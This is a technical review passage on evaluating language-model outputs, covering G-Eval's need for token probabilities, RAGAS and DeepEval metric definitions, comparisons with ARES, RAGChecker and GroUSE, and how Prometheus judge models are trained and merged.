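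G-Eval's formula needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which APIs usually return as logarithms called "logprobs". The leading commercial models of late 2026 mostly do not provide them. OpenAI's API offers them for some models, but according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns them only when the reasoning effort is set to "none", and requesting them at any other setting causes an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort settings from "low" to "max" for that newer model, with no "none". If the rule for GPT-5.2 still applies, GPT-6 Astra provides no token probabilities.

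Google also restricted access to token probabilities after first expanding it. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In 2026 J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user posted an error message stating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature, and added that it had worked until that day.

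Anthropic lets developers reach its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. It also returns only one reply per request, so 20 samples take 20 requests. The newer Claude models reject any temperature below 1, but this isn't an obstacle because G-Eval samples at a temperature of 1.

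Users of these models therefore face roughly the same restriction that Liu and colleagues faced with GPT-4 in 2023. They can estimate the mean by sampling, with the error worked out above, but if the judge reasons before it answers, they pay for that reasoning in every sample. Anyone running an open-weight model can instead read its probabilities directly, as the JudgeMoE team did with all six of its judges.

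## How does RAGAS score an answer without a reference, and does it hold up?

RAGAS produces finely graded scores by counting, so it doesn't need token probabilities. For its main measure, faithfulness, a language model splits an answer into separate claims and judges whether the retrieved passages support each one. The score is the share of claims that are supported. RAGAS also measures answer relevance (whether the answer addresses the question) and context relevance (whether the retrieved passages stick to what the question needs). Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, built the method for developers who keep adjusting a RAG system and have no reference answers to test it on. All the prompts ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

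### Statements, questions and sentences

Faithfulness takes two prompts. The first gives the model the question and the answer, and tells it to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The second gives it the passages and the list of statements, and asks whether the passages support each one. The model writes a brief explanation before each verdict. If S is the set of statements and V the set that the model considers supported, then

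$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Answer relevance works backwards. The model sees only the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. An embedding model turns these questions and the user's question q into vectors, and the score is their average cosine similarity:

$$AR = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

If an answer strays off topic or leaves things out, the questions generated from it should differ from the one the user asked. Es and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy out of this measure.

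For context relevance, the model copies out the sentences in the passages that could help answer the question, without changing them:

$$CR = \frac{\text{extracted sentences}}{\text{all sentences in the passages}}$$

A low score means padding, which costs money to process and can distract the model that writes the answer.

An invented example illustrates all three. A user asks, "When did the Aldery Bridge open?" The search step fetches five sentences from a local guide: the bridge crosses the Tamm, it opened in 1974, it is 212 metres long, about 9,000 cars use it daily, and a fair is held beside it each June. The system replies, "The Aldery Bridge opened in 1974. It is 212 metres long and cost £3 million."

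The reply contains three statements. The guide supports the date and the length but not the cost, so faithfulness is 2/3, or 0.67. If the model generates one question each about the opening date, the length and the cost, and their similarities to the user's question are 1.00, 0.87 and 0.83, answer relevance is their average, 0.90. Only one of the five sentences helps answer the question, so context relevance is 0.20.

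Now suppose the guide swapped two digits, and the bridge really opened in 1947. The table compares the reply with two shorter ones, assuming that every question generated from a short reply matches the user's question.

| Reply | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Gives the right year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, 212 metres, £3 million | 0.67 | 0.90 | No |
| 1974 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| 1947 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

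The short false reply gets full marks for faithfulness, and the true one gets zero. Answer relevance doesn't separate them because RAGAS generates the same question from both, and context relevance is 0.20 in every row because it doesn't depend on the reply. Faithfulness is working as intended, since it tests whether the reply sticks to the sources, which is what a company wants to know if it vouches for its documents. But none of the three measures tests whether the sources are right.

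### The WikiEval test

No public dataset had human judgments of these qualities, so Es and colleagues made one, WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the reported end of the model's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question about the introduction of each page and answered it with that introduction in view. For each quality they then produced a worse alternative:

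- For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered the question without seeing the page.
- For answer relevance, ChatGPT followed an instruction to answer incompletely.
- For context relevance, the team added sentences from pages that link to the original page. Where no page linked to it, ChatGPT extended the text.

Two annotators picked the better item of each pair. They agreed in about 95% of cases on faithfulness and context relevance and in about 90% on answer relevance, and settled the rest by discussion. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method preferred the same item as the annotators. Both baselines gave ChatGPT a definition of the quality being judged. In one it scored each item from 0 to 10, and in the other it ranked the two items.

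| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Direct ranking | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The 0.95 figure is less impressive than it looks because the bad answers were deliberately bad. ChatGPT wrote them without the page, so it could only guess at events it had never read about or decline to answer. A working RAG system makes smaller mistakes, such as one wrong number in an otherwise supported paragraph, and WikiEval has no pairs designed to test those.

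The test of context relevance favoured the formula, because adding sentences to a passage increases the denominator and lowers the score unless the model extracts a good share of the new sentences too. RAGAS still picked the wrong passage in 30% of pairs. Es and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often struggled to select the crucial sentences, especially in long passages.

With fifty pairs, the results are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.85 to 0.98 for faithfulness, 0.65 to 0.87 for answer relevance and 0.56 to 0.81 for context relevance. On context relevance, RAGAS beat the 0-to-10 score by only three or four pairs.

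The baselines were also weak. Random guessing would score 0.50, so direct ranking was at about chance on all three qualities. Even its 0.40 for answer relevance could be chance, since random guessing would score that low about one time in ten. Es and colleagues mention that the order of two answers can influence a model's choice, but they don't describe a check with the order reversed. They also broke ties between 0-to-10 scores at random, which pulls the scoring baseline towards 0.50. The comparison is decent evidence that splitting the task into small steps helped GPT-3.5, but it provides little evidence about how RAGAS compares with a well-written prompt or with a stronger model.

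### What the library measures now

Developers mostly know RAGAS as a software library, and its measures now differ from those in the paper. The library keeps faithfulness and answer relevance but replaces context relevance with context precision and context recall. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, rebuilt these four core measures for the programming language R.

Context recall needs a reference answer. The judge splits the reference into statements, and the score is the share of them that the retrieved passages support. Context precision depends on the order of the passages. The judge marks each of the K passages as useful (v = 1) or not (v = 0), and

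$$CP = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k P_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k}$$

where P_k is the share of useful passages among the first k. If only the first of five passages is useful, context precision is 1, however irrelevant the other four are. If only the third is useful, it is 1/3. The original context relevance punished padding wherever it stood, whereas this measure ignores everything after the last useful passage.

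Other measures in the library also use references. *Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework* (Dong, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) lists one called factual correctness in version 0.3.3, which compares the answer with a reference answer. This kind of check would catch the wrong year in the bridge example. Only some RAGAS measures now work without references, so a "RAGAS score" is hard to interpret without the name of the measure and the version.

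The library also penalizes refusals, even when a developer wants the system to admit ignorance. If a system answers that the passages don't contain the information, the relevance prompt classifies the answer as noncommittal and the relevance score is zero. The faithfulness metric has nothing to check, because a refusal makes no factual statement. Rehman and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their test for this reason.

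### Unsupported or contradicted?

DeepEval, another open-source library, has measures with the same names and different definitions. Its faithfulness score drops only for claims that contradict the passages:

$$F_{\text{DeepEval}} = \frac{\text{claims that do not contradict the passages}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Its answer relevance is the share of claims that are relevant to the question, with no regenerated questions and no embeddings. Applied by hand to the first reply about the Aldery Bridge, the two sets of definitions give very different results:

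| Measure | RAGAS | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Answer relevance | 0.90 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The guide doesn't give the cost, so it neither supports nor contradicts the £3 million figure. Only the date answers the question, so DeepEval scores relevance at one third. In RAGAS, however, the regenerated questions all resemble the original because they are about the same bridge.

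Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of searching 40,181 passages, using 250 questions from the BioASQ dataset. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also served as DeepEval's judge. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, but rose to 0.978, the highest score in the study, when the model got no passages.

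Bal and Puhan call this an artefact of the definition, since an answer can't contradict passages that don't exist. Under the RAGAS definition, a claim with no passage behind it is unsupported, so the same answers should have scored near zero. The problem did show up in answer relevance, which was 0.287 without passages and 0.658 to 0.701 with them. The two definitions are easy to confuse because the paper's methods section describes faithfulness as support from the context, and the definition by contradiction appears only with the results.

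### Comparisons with ARES and RAGChecker

The earliest competing method to be tested against RAGAS was ARES, which trains small judge models instead of prompting a large one. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) had a language model write questions about the documents in use, with good and bad answers, then used these examples to train a separate 304-million-parameter judge for each quality being scored. ARES then corrects the judges' average scores with a few hundred human labels, using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

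The comparison used nine mock RAG systems for each of six datasets. Each mock system is a mixture of right and wrong items. The share of right items rises from 70% to 90% across the nine systems in steps of 2.5 points, so the correct ranking is known in advance. The table gives averages over the six datasets, calculated from the published results. The RAGAS scores come from version 0.0.18 with GPT-3.5.

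| | Context relevance | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of systems (Kendall's τ), RAGAS | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ranking of systems (Kendall's τ), ARES | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy on single items, RAGAS | 23% | 74% |
| Accuracy on single items, ARES | 83% | 88% |

RAGAS ranked the systems fairly well on context relevance but misjudged about three quarters of the individual passages. That is far less accurate than a coin toss, which suggests that RAGAS and the datasets define relevance differently. The datasets label each passage as relevant or irrelevant, whereas RAGAS measures the share of its sentences that are needed for the answer. A relevant passage with one useful sentence in five therefore scores 0.20 and looks irrelevant. If nearly all relevant passages score low but irrelevant ones score even lower, the averages can still put the systems in the right order.

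ARES's accuracy should also be compared with that of a judge that approves everything. The mock systems were right 80% of the time on average, so such a judge would be about 80% accurate if Saad-Falcon and colleagues computed accuracy on the same mixtures. For context relevance, ARES was only slightly above 80%.

On ten real systems that combined different search methods and language models, ARES had an average τ of 0.91 for context relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance. RAGAS was 0.16 and 0.15 lower. ARES was clearly ahead, but it had trained on the documents in question and had human labels, while RAGAS had neither. The comparison also leaves out faithfulness, the measure on which RAGAS had done best, because the datasets contained no human-labelled unsupported answers.

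*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) went back to using reference answers. It extracts claims from both the system's answer and the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports, and F1 combines the two. The calculation is the same as for token F1 but uses claims instead of words, so a paraphrase no longer lowers the score.

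RAGChecker also compares the claims with the passages to find out where an error came from. Suppose the reference answer for the Aldery Bridge is "It opened in 1947." The system copied the wrong date, 1974, from a passage, so RAGChecker counts that error as noise sensitivity. The £3 million figure appears in neither the reference nor the passages, so it counts as hallucination. If the system had answered "1947" even though its passage said 1974, the claim would count as self-knowledge. One weakness of the method is that it counts the true claim that the bridge is 212 metres long as incorrect, because the reference doesn't mention the length.

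Ru and colleagues ran eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. In the system that combined the better search method with the model Mixtral-8x7B, the passages supported 95.2% of the claims, but the reference answers supported only 53.1%. Some of that gap comes from harmless extra detail, like the length of the bridge. Even so, a developer who saw only the faithfulness score would think much more highly of this system than one who saw both scores.

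They then tested the evaluators on 280 pairs of answers from these systems. Two annotators said which answer was better and by how much, on a five-step scale. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the annotators' overall preference and the difference between the evaluator's scores for the two answers. It shows the best measure from each library, including TruLens. The prompted judges used Llama-3-70B.

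| Measure | Uses a reference answer? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ARES, answer relevance | No | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.34 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.35 |
| TruLens, answer relevance | No | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.43 |
| RAGAS, answer similarity | Yes | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker | Yes | 0.62 |
| Second annotator | – | 0.70 |

The best RAGAS measure, at 0.48, was answer similarity, which compares the embeddings of the answer and the reference. Every reference-free RAGAS measure in the comparison scored lower. ROUGE-L also did better than the reference-free measures from ARES and TruLens. The annotators judged correctness and completeness, which faithfulness isn't meant to measure, so the result is stronger evidence against using RAGAS scores as a stand-in for overall quality than against RAGAS's definitions.

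ARES, which beat RAGAS in the ARES paper, came last here. Each of the three papers found that its own method performed best, so none is a neutral comparison. The papers also used different datasets and asked people different questions.

### Unit tests for evaluators

An evaluator can prefer the better of two answers and still give both the wrong score. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison et al., 2024) tests for this with 144 small cases, 16 for each of nine questions. The answer and the passages vary slightly across the 16 cases, so that each case isolates one fault or one kind of good answer.

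They list seven ways in which an answer based on passages can fail. RAGAS covers two of them, irrelevant information and unsupported claims. It has no measure for an answer that omits something the passages contain, for a wrong citation, or for a system that refuses a question its passages could answer.

Three annotators estimated the share of relevant facts and the share of faithful facts in each answer. RAGAS and DeepEval, each with GPT-4 as the judge, passed a test if their score was within 0.2 of the annotators' average. That margin is generous, since two annotators differed by about 0.05 on average. Both libraries still failed many of the tests.

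In one case, an answer about the relationship between Pluto and Neptune explains their orbits, then adds an old theory that Pluto once circled Neptune and a remark about the moon Triton. The annotators considered all of it faithful, but RAGAS gave it a faithfulness score of 0.75. The judge clearly made an error, because irrelevant additions should lower the relevance score and not the faithfulness score.

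In another case, a long answer explains why the dome of the Pantheon is so solid. The annotators found all of it relevant, but RAGAS gave it 0.72 for relevance. This failure is less serious, because the test compares a cosine similarity with a share of facts. It does show that a score of 0.72 should not be read as 72% of the answer being relevant.

Some of the cases require the evaluator to give full marks to an answer that accurately repeats absurd information from the passages. A judge that relies on outside knowledge fails these cases.

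Muller and colleagues also wrote their own prompts for six criteria. GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests with these prompts, and people passed 96%. This shows that GPT-4 could do the task, so the problem was probably the design of the RAGAS prompts. But the new prompts had an advantage, because Muller and colleagues wrote them with these kinds of tests in mind and showed the judge a reference answer.

The same prompts gave very different results with other judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 71% of the tests and Llama-3-70B passed 79%. The larger version of Prometheus 2 passed only 55%, while Mixtral-8x7B, the general model it was trained from, passed 75%. The scoring format may explain part of the gap, since Prometheus 2 was trained to give scores from 1 to 5 and most of the criteria here call for a yes, a no or "not applicable". It can't explain all of it, because Prometheus 2 also trailed Mixtral on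 relevance, by 62% to 81%, and relevance was scored from 1 to 5. Yet its relevance scores correlated better with GPT-4's than Mixtral's did, so a judge can put answers in roughly the right order and still misjudge the clear-cut cases.

### Three tests against people in 2026

The R version of RAGAS came with a new comparison to human judgment. Rehman and colleagues asked 30 questions about each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the answers. Two annotators then assessed the same passages and statements as the judge. The table shows the results for faithfulness.

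| Text | Statements | Agreement, judge and humans | κ, judge and humans | κ, two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 131 | 90.1% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 93.1% | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 90.3% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Nearly all the statements were supported, so the agreement above 90% that Rehman and colleagues describe as very strong is weak evidence that the judge can find unsupported ones. For the policy brief, the annotators' agreement with each other (95.4%) and their κ together imply that they marked about 6% of statements as unsupported. Marking every statement as supported would therefore have matched the annotators about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the annotators hardly ever rejected the same statements. This is a poor result for a measure whose purpose is to find unsupported statements,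 though it rests on few errors and a small model.

The judge did better at recognising useful passages, where both verdicts were common. Its κ was 0.59 to 0.72 on this task, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 for the two annotators.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested four libraries (RAGAS, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) on a system that the telecoms company Orange was developing. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about the company's documents, with reference answers for the 81 that the documents could answer. GPT-3.5 generated the system's answers, and two evaluators scored them from 1 to 5 on a rubric combining factual accuracy and relevance. The two evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.85.

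The faithfulness and hallucination measures, which don't use the reference answer, correlated only weakly with the human scores. The weak result for faithfulness is expected, since the evaluators were judging whether answers were right. RAGChecker's measures did very well, particularly recall. METEOR, a 2005 translation metric that matches words along with their stems and synonyms, did surprisingly well. With 96 questions, the confidence intervals are wide, so the order of measures with similar correlations is uncertain.

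Among the retrieval measures, DeepEval's contextual precision correlated above 0.5 with the share of the reference passages that the system had found, although the measure didn't use those passages. Some RAGAS retrieval measures use no language model and instead count the character edits between retrieved and reference passages. These correlated very weakly with that share, probably because the reference passages were often just a few words long and the retrieved ones much longer.

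RAGChecker's claim recall, another retrieval measure, correlated at nearly 0.7 with the human scores for the answers. Brabant distrusts this figure because the study covers only one system, so a measure could correlate well with the human scores just by reflecting which questions were easy.

The most favourable recent evidence for RAGAS comes from *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, October 2026). The paper used RAGAS 0.4 with GPT-5.1 as the judge and checked the faithfulness scores on 50 answers. Two experts scored the same answers from 0 to 1 without seeing each other's scores or the judge's.

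| | Two experts | RAGAS and expert 1 | RAGAS and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

This is much better than the result with GPT-4o-mini, likely because the judge was stronger and because the answers varied more in quality, which makes a correlation easier to detect. The judge still agreed with the experts clearly less than they agreed with each other. It came within 0.1 of the first expert's score on 54% of the answers, while the second expert did so on 80%.

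The scores depend on which model is the judge. On a separate sample of 80 answers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores within 0.1 of each other about two thirds of the time, with a τ-b of 0.38. On 220 other answers, the correlation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 was only 0.44. The team also dropped the library's context recall metric from the study because it was systematically unreliable with GPT-5.1.

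The style of an answer also affects its faithfulness score. Levy and colleagues had the same model answer 50 questions from the same passages in three styles. Answers in one short sentence scored 0.82 for faithfulness, answers with no instruction about length 0.86, and detailed answers 0.64. Longer answers make more claims, so they have more chances to include an unsupported one. But in another comparison, a prompt that asked for a supporting passage for every claim raised faithfulness from 0.61 to 0.77, despite producing longer answers than the one-sentence prompt it replaced. A developer who changes the answer prompt and the search method together can't tell from the faithfulness score which change helped.

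Across 113 configurations of the RAG system, better retrieval didn't reliably produce higher faithfulness (the correlation was −0.01). A system's answer can be faithful to the retrieved passages even when those passages don't contain the correct answer.

Finally, the researchers checked whether RAGAS could rank 12 configurations with similar scores. Two language-model annotators compared pairs of answers, and their ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. The researchers had deliberately picked pairs with nearly equal scores, 79% of the judgments were ties, and a correlation of that size among 12 items could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that RAGAS ranks systems backwards. Given this result, though, a lead of a few hundredths in faithfulness is a poor reason to choose one system over another.

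## How does Prometheus learn to grade by a rubric?

G-Eval and RAGAS prompt a general model for their judgments, while Prometheus is a model fine-tuned to grade. Its developers, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), wanted a judge that anyone could run and that would grade by whatever rubric the user wrote, for instance whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss. They took an open model, Llama-2-Chat (with 7 or 13 billion parameters), and trained it further on 100,000 examples of grading. GPT-4 wrote almost all of these examples and so served as the teacher model, the stronger model whose judgments the smaller one learns to reproduce.

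### Answers written to order

Kim and colleagues call the training set the Feedback Collection. They built it in four steps:

1. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, with scores from 1 to 5.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these rubrics at a time and asked for a new one, then had GPT-4 paraphrase the results. This produced 1,000 rubrics.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to which the criterion applies, each with a reference answer that would earn a 5.
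4. For each of the 20,000 instructions, GPT-4 wrote five more responses, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score.

Each score therefore has exactly 20,000 examples, so the model can't do well in training by favouring one score. The prompt in the last step also included an instruction to match the number of sentences in the reference answer. Without that instruction, good answers would probably have been longer than bad ones, and the model could have learned to give longer answers higher scores.

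GPT-4 wrote each response in Prometheus's training data to fit a score chosen in advance, whereas in most rating datasets somebody reads a text and then scores it. This is an easy way to get bad and middling answers, but the label is only the intended score, so a response written as a 2 may deserve a 3.

We can estimate how often this matters from the Feedback Bench, a test set that GPT-4 produced by the same procedure. When GPT-4 graded these responses without knowing what score each was written to earn, its grades had a correlation of only 0.74 with the intended scores, so the two share about 55% of their variance. Random variation in GPT-4's grading explains only part of the gap, because its repeated gradings of the same answers on three other benchmarks had correlations of 0.84 to 0.95. Either many responses missed their intended scores or GPT-4 often misjudged them, and we can't tell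 which from the correlation.

### One graded item

The following item comes from the Feedback Bench and has the same parts as a training item. The first four rows are the judge's input, and the last two are what it has to write.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it. |
| Rubric | Can a non-expert understand the response? The descriptions run from full of jargon (1) through somewhat clear but still challenging (3) to completely clear (5). |
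| Reference answer | Compares plants to chefs, leaves to solar panels and roots to straws, and goes through the ingredients one at a time. |
| Response to grade | Calls photosynthesis a biochemical reaction, gives four chemical formulas, and uses the words "chlorophyll" and "chloroplasts". |
| Feedback | The explanation is decent and uses analogies, but the technical terms and formulas could confuse a non-expert. A simpler analogy and a step-by-step description would help. |
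| Score | 3 |

GPT-4's feedback praises analogies that the response doesn't contain. It also ends with the exact closing phrase that the data-generation prompt required, so GPT-4 was probably told to write feedback for a score of 3. Feedback written to justify a given score may not be a sound reason for it. Prometheus also gave the response a 3, though it listed "oxygen" as a difficult term.

Prometheus writes its feedback before the score so that the score can depend on it. The user also gets an explanation to check. To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version to give scores without feedback. On the Feedback Bench, where GPT-4 wrote each answer to match an assigned score, the correlation with those scores fell from 0.860 to 0.668. On Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat questions, the correlation with GPT-4's grades fell only from 0.457 to 0.413. Writing feedback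 therefore helps much less on answers that GPT-4 didn't write to match an assigned score.

### Agreement with people and with GPT-4

The results depend heavily on what Prometheus is compared with. The table gives Pearson correlations for the 13-billion-parameter model, except in the last row, which gives percentage agreement.

| Ground truth | Test set | Prometheus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
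| Human scores | 45 items from three sets | 0.897 | 0.392 | 0.882 |
| Scores that GPT-4 wrote to | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.860 | 0.563 | 0.743 |
| GPT-4's grades | Vicuna Bench | 0.466 | 0.270 | 0.925 |
| GPT-4's grades | MT-Bench | 0.473 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4's grades | FLASK | 0.467 | 0.422 | 0.835 |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench pairs | 57.7% | 57.1% | 63.9% |

The first row is the best-known result, but 45 items is a small sample. The usual confidence interval for a correlation uses the transformation

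$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Prometheus's correlation with these raters (r = 0.897, n = 45) has a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.94, calculated from a Fisher z of 1.457 with a standard error of 0.154. GPT-4's interval is almost the same, at 0.79 to 0.93, while GPT-3.5's is 0.11 to 0.61. Prometheus therefore agreed with the raters much better than GPT-3.5 did, but the test is far too small to rank it against GPT-4.

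The 45 items also seem to have suited Prometheus unusually well. If two judges both correlate strongly with the same human scores, they can't correlate weakly with each other. The lowest possible correlation between Prometheus (P) and GPT-4 (G), given their correlations with the human scores (H), is

$$r_{PG} \ge r_{PH}\,r_{GH} - \sqrt{(1-r_{PH}^2)(1-r_{GH}^2)} = 0.791 - 0.208 \approx 0.58$$

The correlation was only about 0.47 on the full Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, two of the three sources of these items. Some of the difference may come from the third source, the Feedback Bench, where Prometheus performs best.

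Kim and colleagues had also excluded maths and coding questions from the human test, and one of their own examples shows that Prometheus can miss a coding error. A C++ program is supposed to count how often one word occurs in a file, but its loop overwrites the search word with every word it reads, so it counts all of them. GPT-4 noticed the mistake and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus called the program correct and gave it a 5.

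The annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. Nine annotators worked in three groups, so each comparison had at most 135 judgments. Even if all 135 counted and were independent, the 95% confidence interval would have a lower bound of about 50%.

The feedback that annotators prefer may also be incorrect. One question describes a man in the morning whose shadow falls to his right, and asks which way he is facing. The answer is south, because the shadow points west. The response under review said east. GPT-4's feedback gave the right direction, but annotators rejected it as too abstract. Prometheus's feedback was more specific but incorrectly said he was facing west.

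The 0.860 on the Feedback Bench is Prometheus's correlation with the scores GPT-4 was told to aim for when it wrote the responses. This is how Prometheus can beat GPT-4 itself, which had 0.743. Prometheus had seen 100,000 examples of responses GPT-4 wrote to deserve a given score, while GPT-4 had to judge each response from the rubric and the reference answer. On the other three benchmarks, where the answers came from real chatbots and the target was GPT-4's actual grades, the correlation fell to about 0.47. Kim and colleagues suggest that the shorter questions in these benchmarks caused the drop, but the change from assigned scores to actual grades is at least as plausible a cause.

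For the MT-Bench preferences, Prometheus scored the two answers separately, without a reference answer, and the answer with the higher score counted as its choice. Random guessing would agree with people 34% of the time because ties are possible. Prometheus agreed with people more often than a Llama-2-Chat model of the same size that had not been trained to grade (52.3%), but no more often than GPT-3.5.

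### Prometheus 2 merges two judges

The first Prometheus can only score answers, but *Prometheus 2* can also compare two answers directly. Kim and colleagues built the Preference Collection, the training data for these comparisons, from the Feedback Collection. They paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways, which gave 200,000 pairs, and labeled the response written to earn the higher score as the better one. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback on what the two responses in each pair share and where they differ.

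Any errors in the target scores carry over to these pairs. Four of the ten pairs differ by only one point, so a response that missed its target can easily reverse the verdict. Annotators found the feedback consistent with the verdict in 99.5% of the 200 items they checked, but this doesn't test whether the verdict was right.

The obvious next step would be to train one model on both datasets. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model, one to score and one to compare, and then averaged their weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. If θ_d is the weights of the scoring model and θ_p those of the comparing model, the merged model is

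$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.54 in one model and 0.48 in the other becomes 0.51. The table compares this approach with the alternatives. "Scoring" is the mean correlation with GPT-4's grades on three benchmarks, and "comparing" is the mean agreement with human preferences on three others.

| Training | Scoring, Mistral-7B | Comparing, Mistral-7B | Scoring, Mixtral-8x7B | Comparing, Mixtral-8x7B |
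|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scoring only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparing only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both datasets together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two models, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Compared with training on scores alone, training on both datasets together made scoring worse, while merging improved it. The mean of 0.624 is probably slightly too high because it includes a FLASK correlation of 0.659, which is the larger model's result. The main results table gives 0.617 for the smaller model, which lowers the mean to 0.610, still the highest in the column.

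The benefit of merging seems to come from combining the two tasks, rather than from averaging two models so that their random errors partly cancel. To test this, Kim and colleagues merged two scoring models trained with different random seeds, and the mean correlation fell from 0.539 to 0.517. Merging two comparing models didn't help either. Kim and colleagues have no theory of why merging works better than joint training.

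The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which works on the changes that training made to the base model's weights, θ_init. It sets a random share p of these changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the expected change stays the same. If D stands for this operation, the basic form is

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \alpha\,D(\theta_d - \theta_{\text{init}}) + (1-\alpha)\,D(\theta_p - \theta_{\text{init}})$$

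With p = 0.5, a change of +0.04 becomes either 0 or +0.08. The idea is that many changes are redundant, and dropping some of them leaves fewer conflicts between the two models. In practice, the choice between DARE-Linear and a plain average hardly mattered. On a combined index of all eight benchmarks, the 7B model scored 83.3 with DARE-Linear and 82.9 with the plain average. The paper's settings table lists the plain average for this model, but the published results match DARE-Linear.

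FLASK is a much larger test against human scores than the original 45 items. People scored its 2,000 chatbot responses to 200 prompts on 12 broad criteria, such as factuality and readability. All the judges in the table saw a reference answer.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores on FLASK |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.377 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.420 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 0.449 |
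| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.545 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.679 |

On FLASK, Prometheus 2 closes about half the gap between the original Prometheus and GPT-4. The original has a correlation of 0.449 with human raters on this test, half the 0.897 from the first human test. The two tests used different raters and criteria, but FLASK is the better guide to how well the model grades ordinary chatbot answers.

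The training helped less with matching human preferences on MT-Bench. With ties left out, the larger Prometheus 2 agreed with people on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.4% for Mixtral without this training and 79.9% for GPT-4. The smaller model improved more, from 63.8% to 70.8%.

Specialised training also limits Prometheus 2 to scoring from 1 to 5 or choosing between two answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a judge trained on one or two formats loses the flexibility to use others.

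### How much does it depend on the reference answer?

In the 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus with one part of the input or output missing.

| Version | Feedback Bench, rubrics seen in training | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
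| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt Prometheus's performance most on all three tests, more than removing the rubric it is known for. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The training data probably adds to the effect, because GPT-4 wrote both the reference answer and the top-scoring response as examples of a 5, so a response's distance from the reference is a strong clue to its score.

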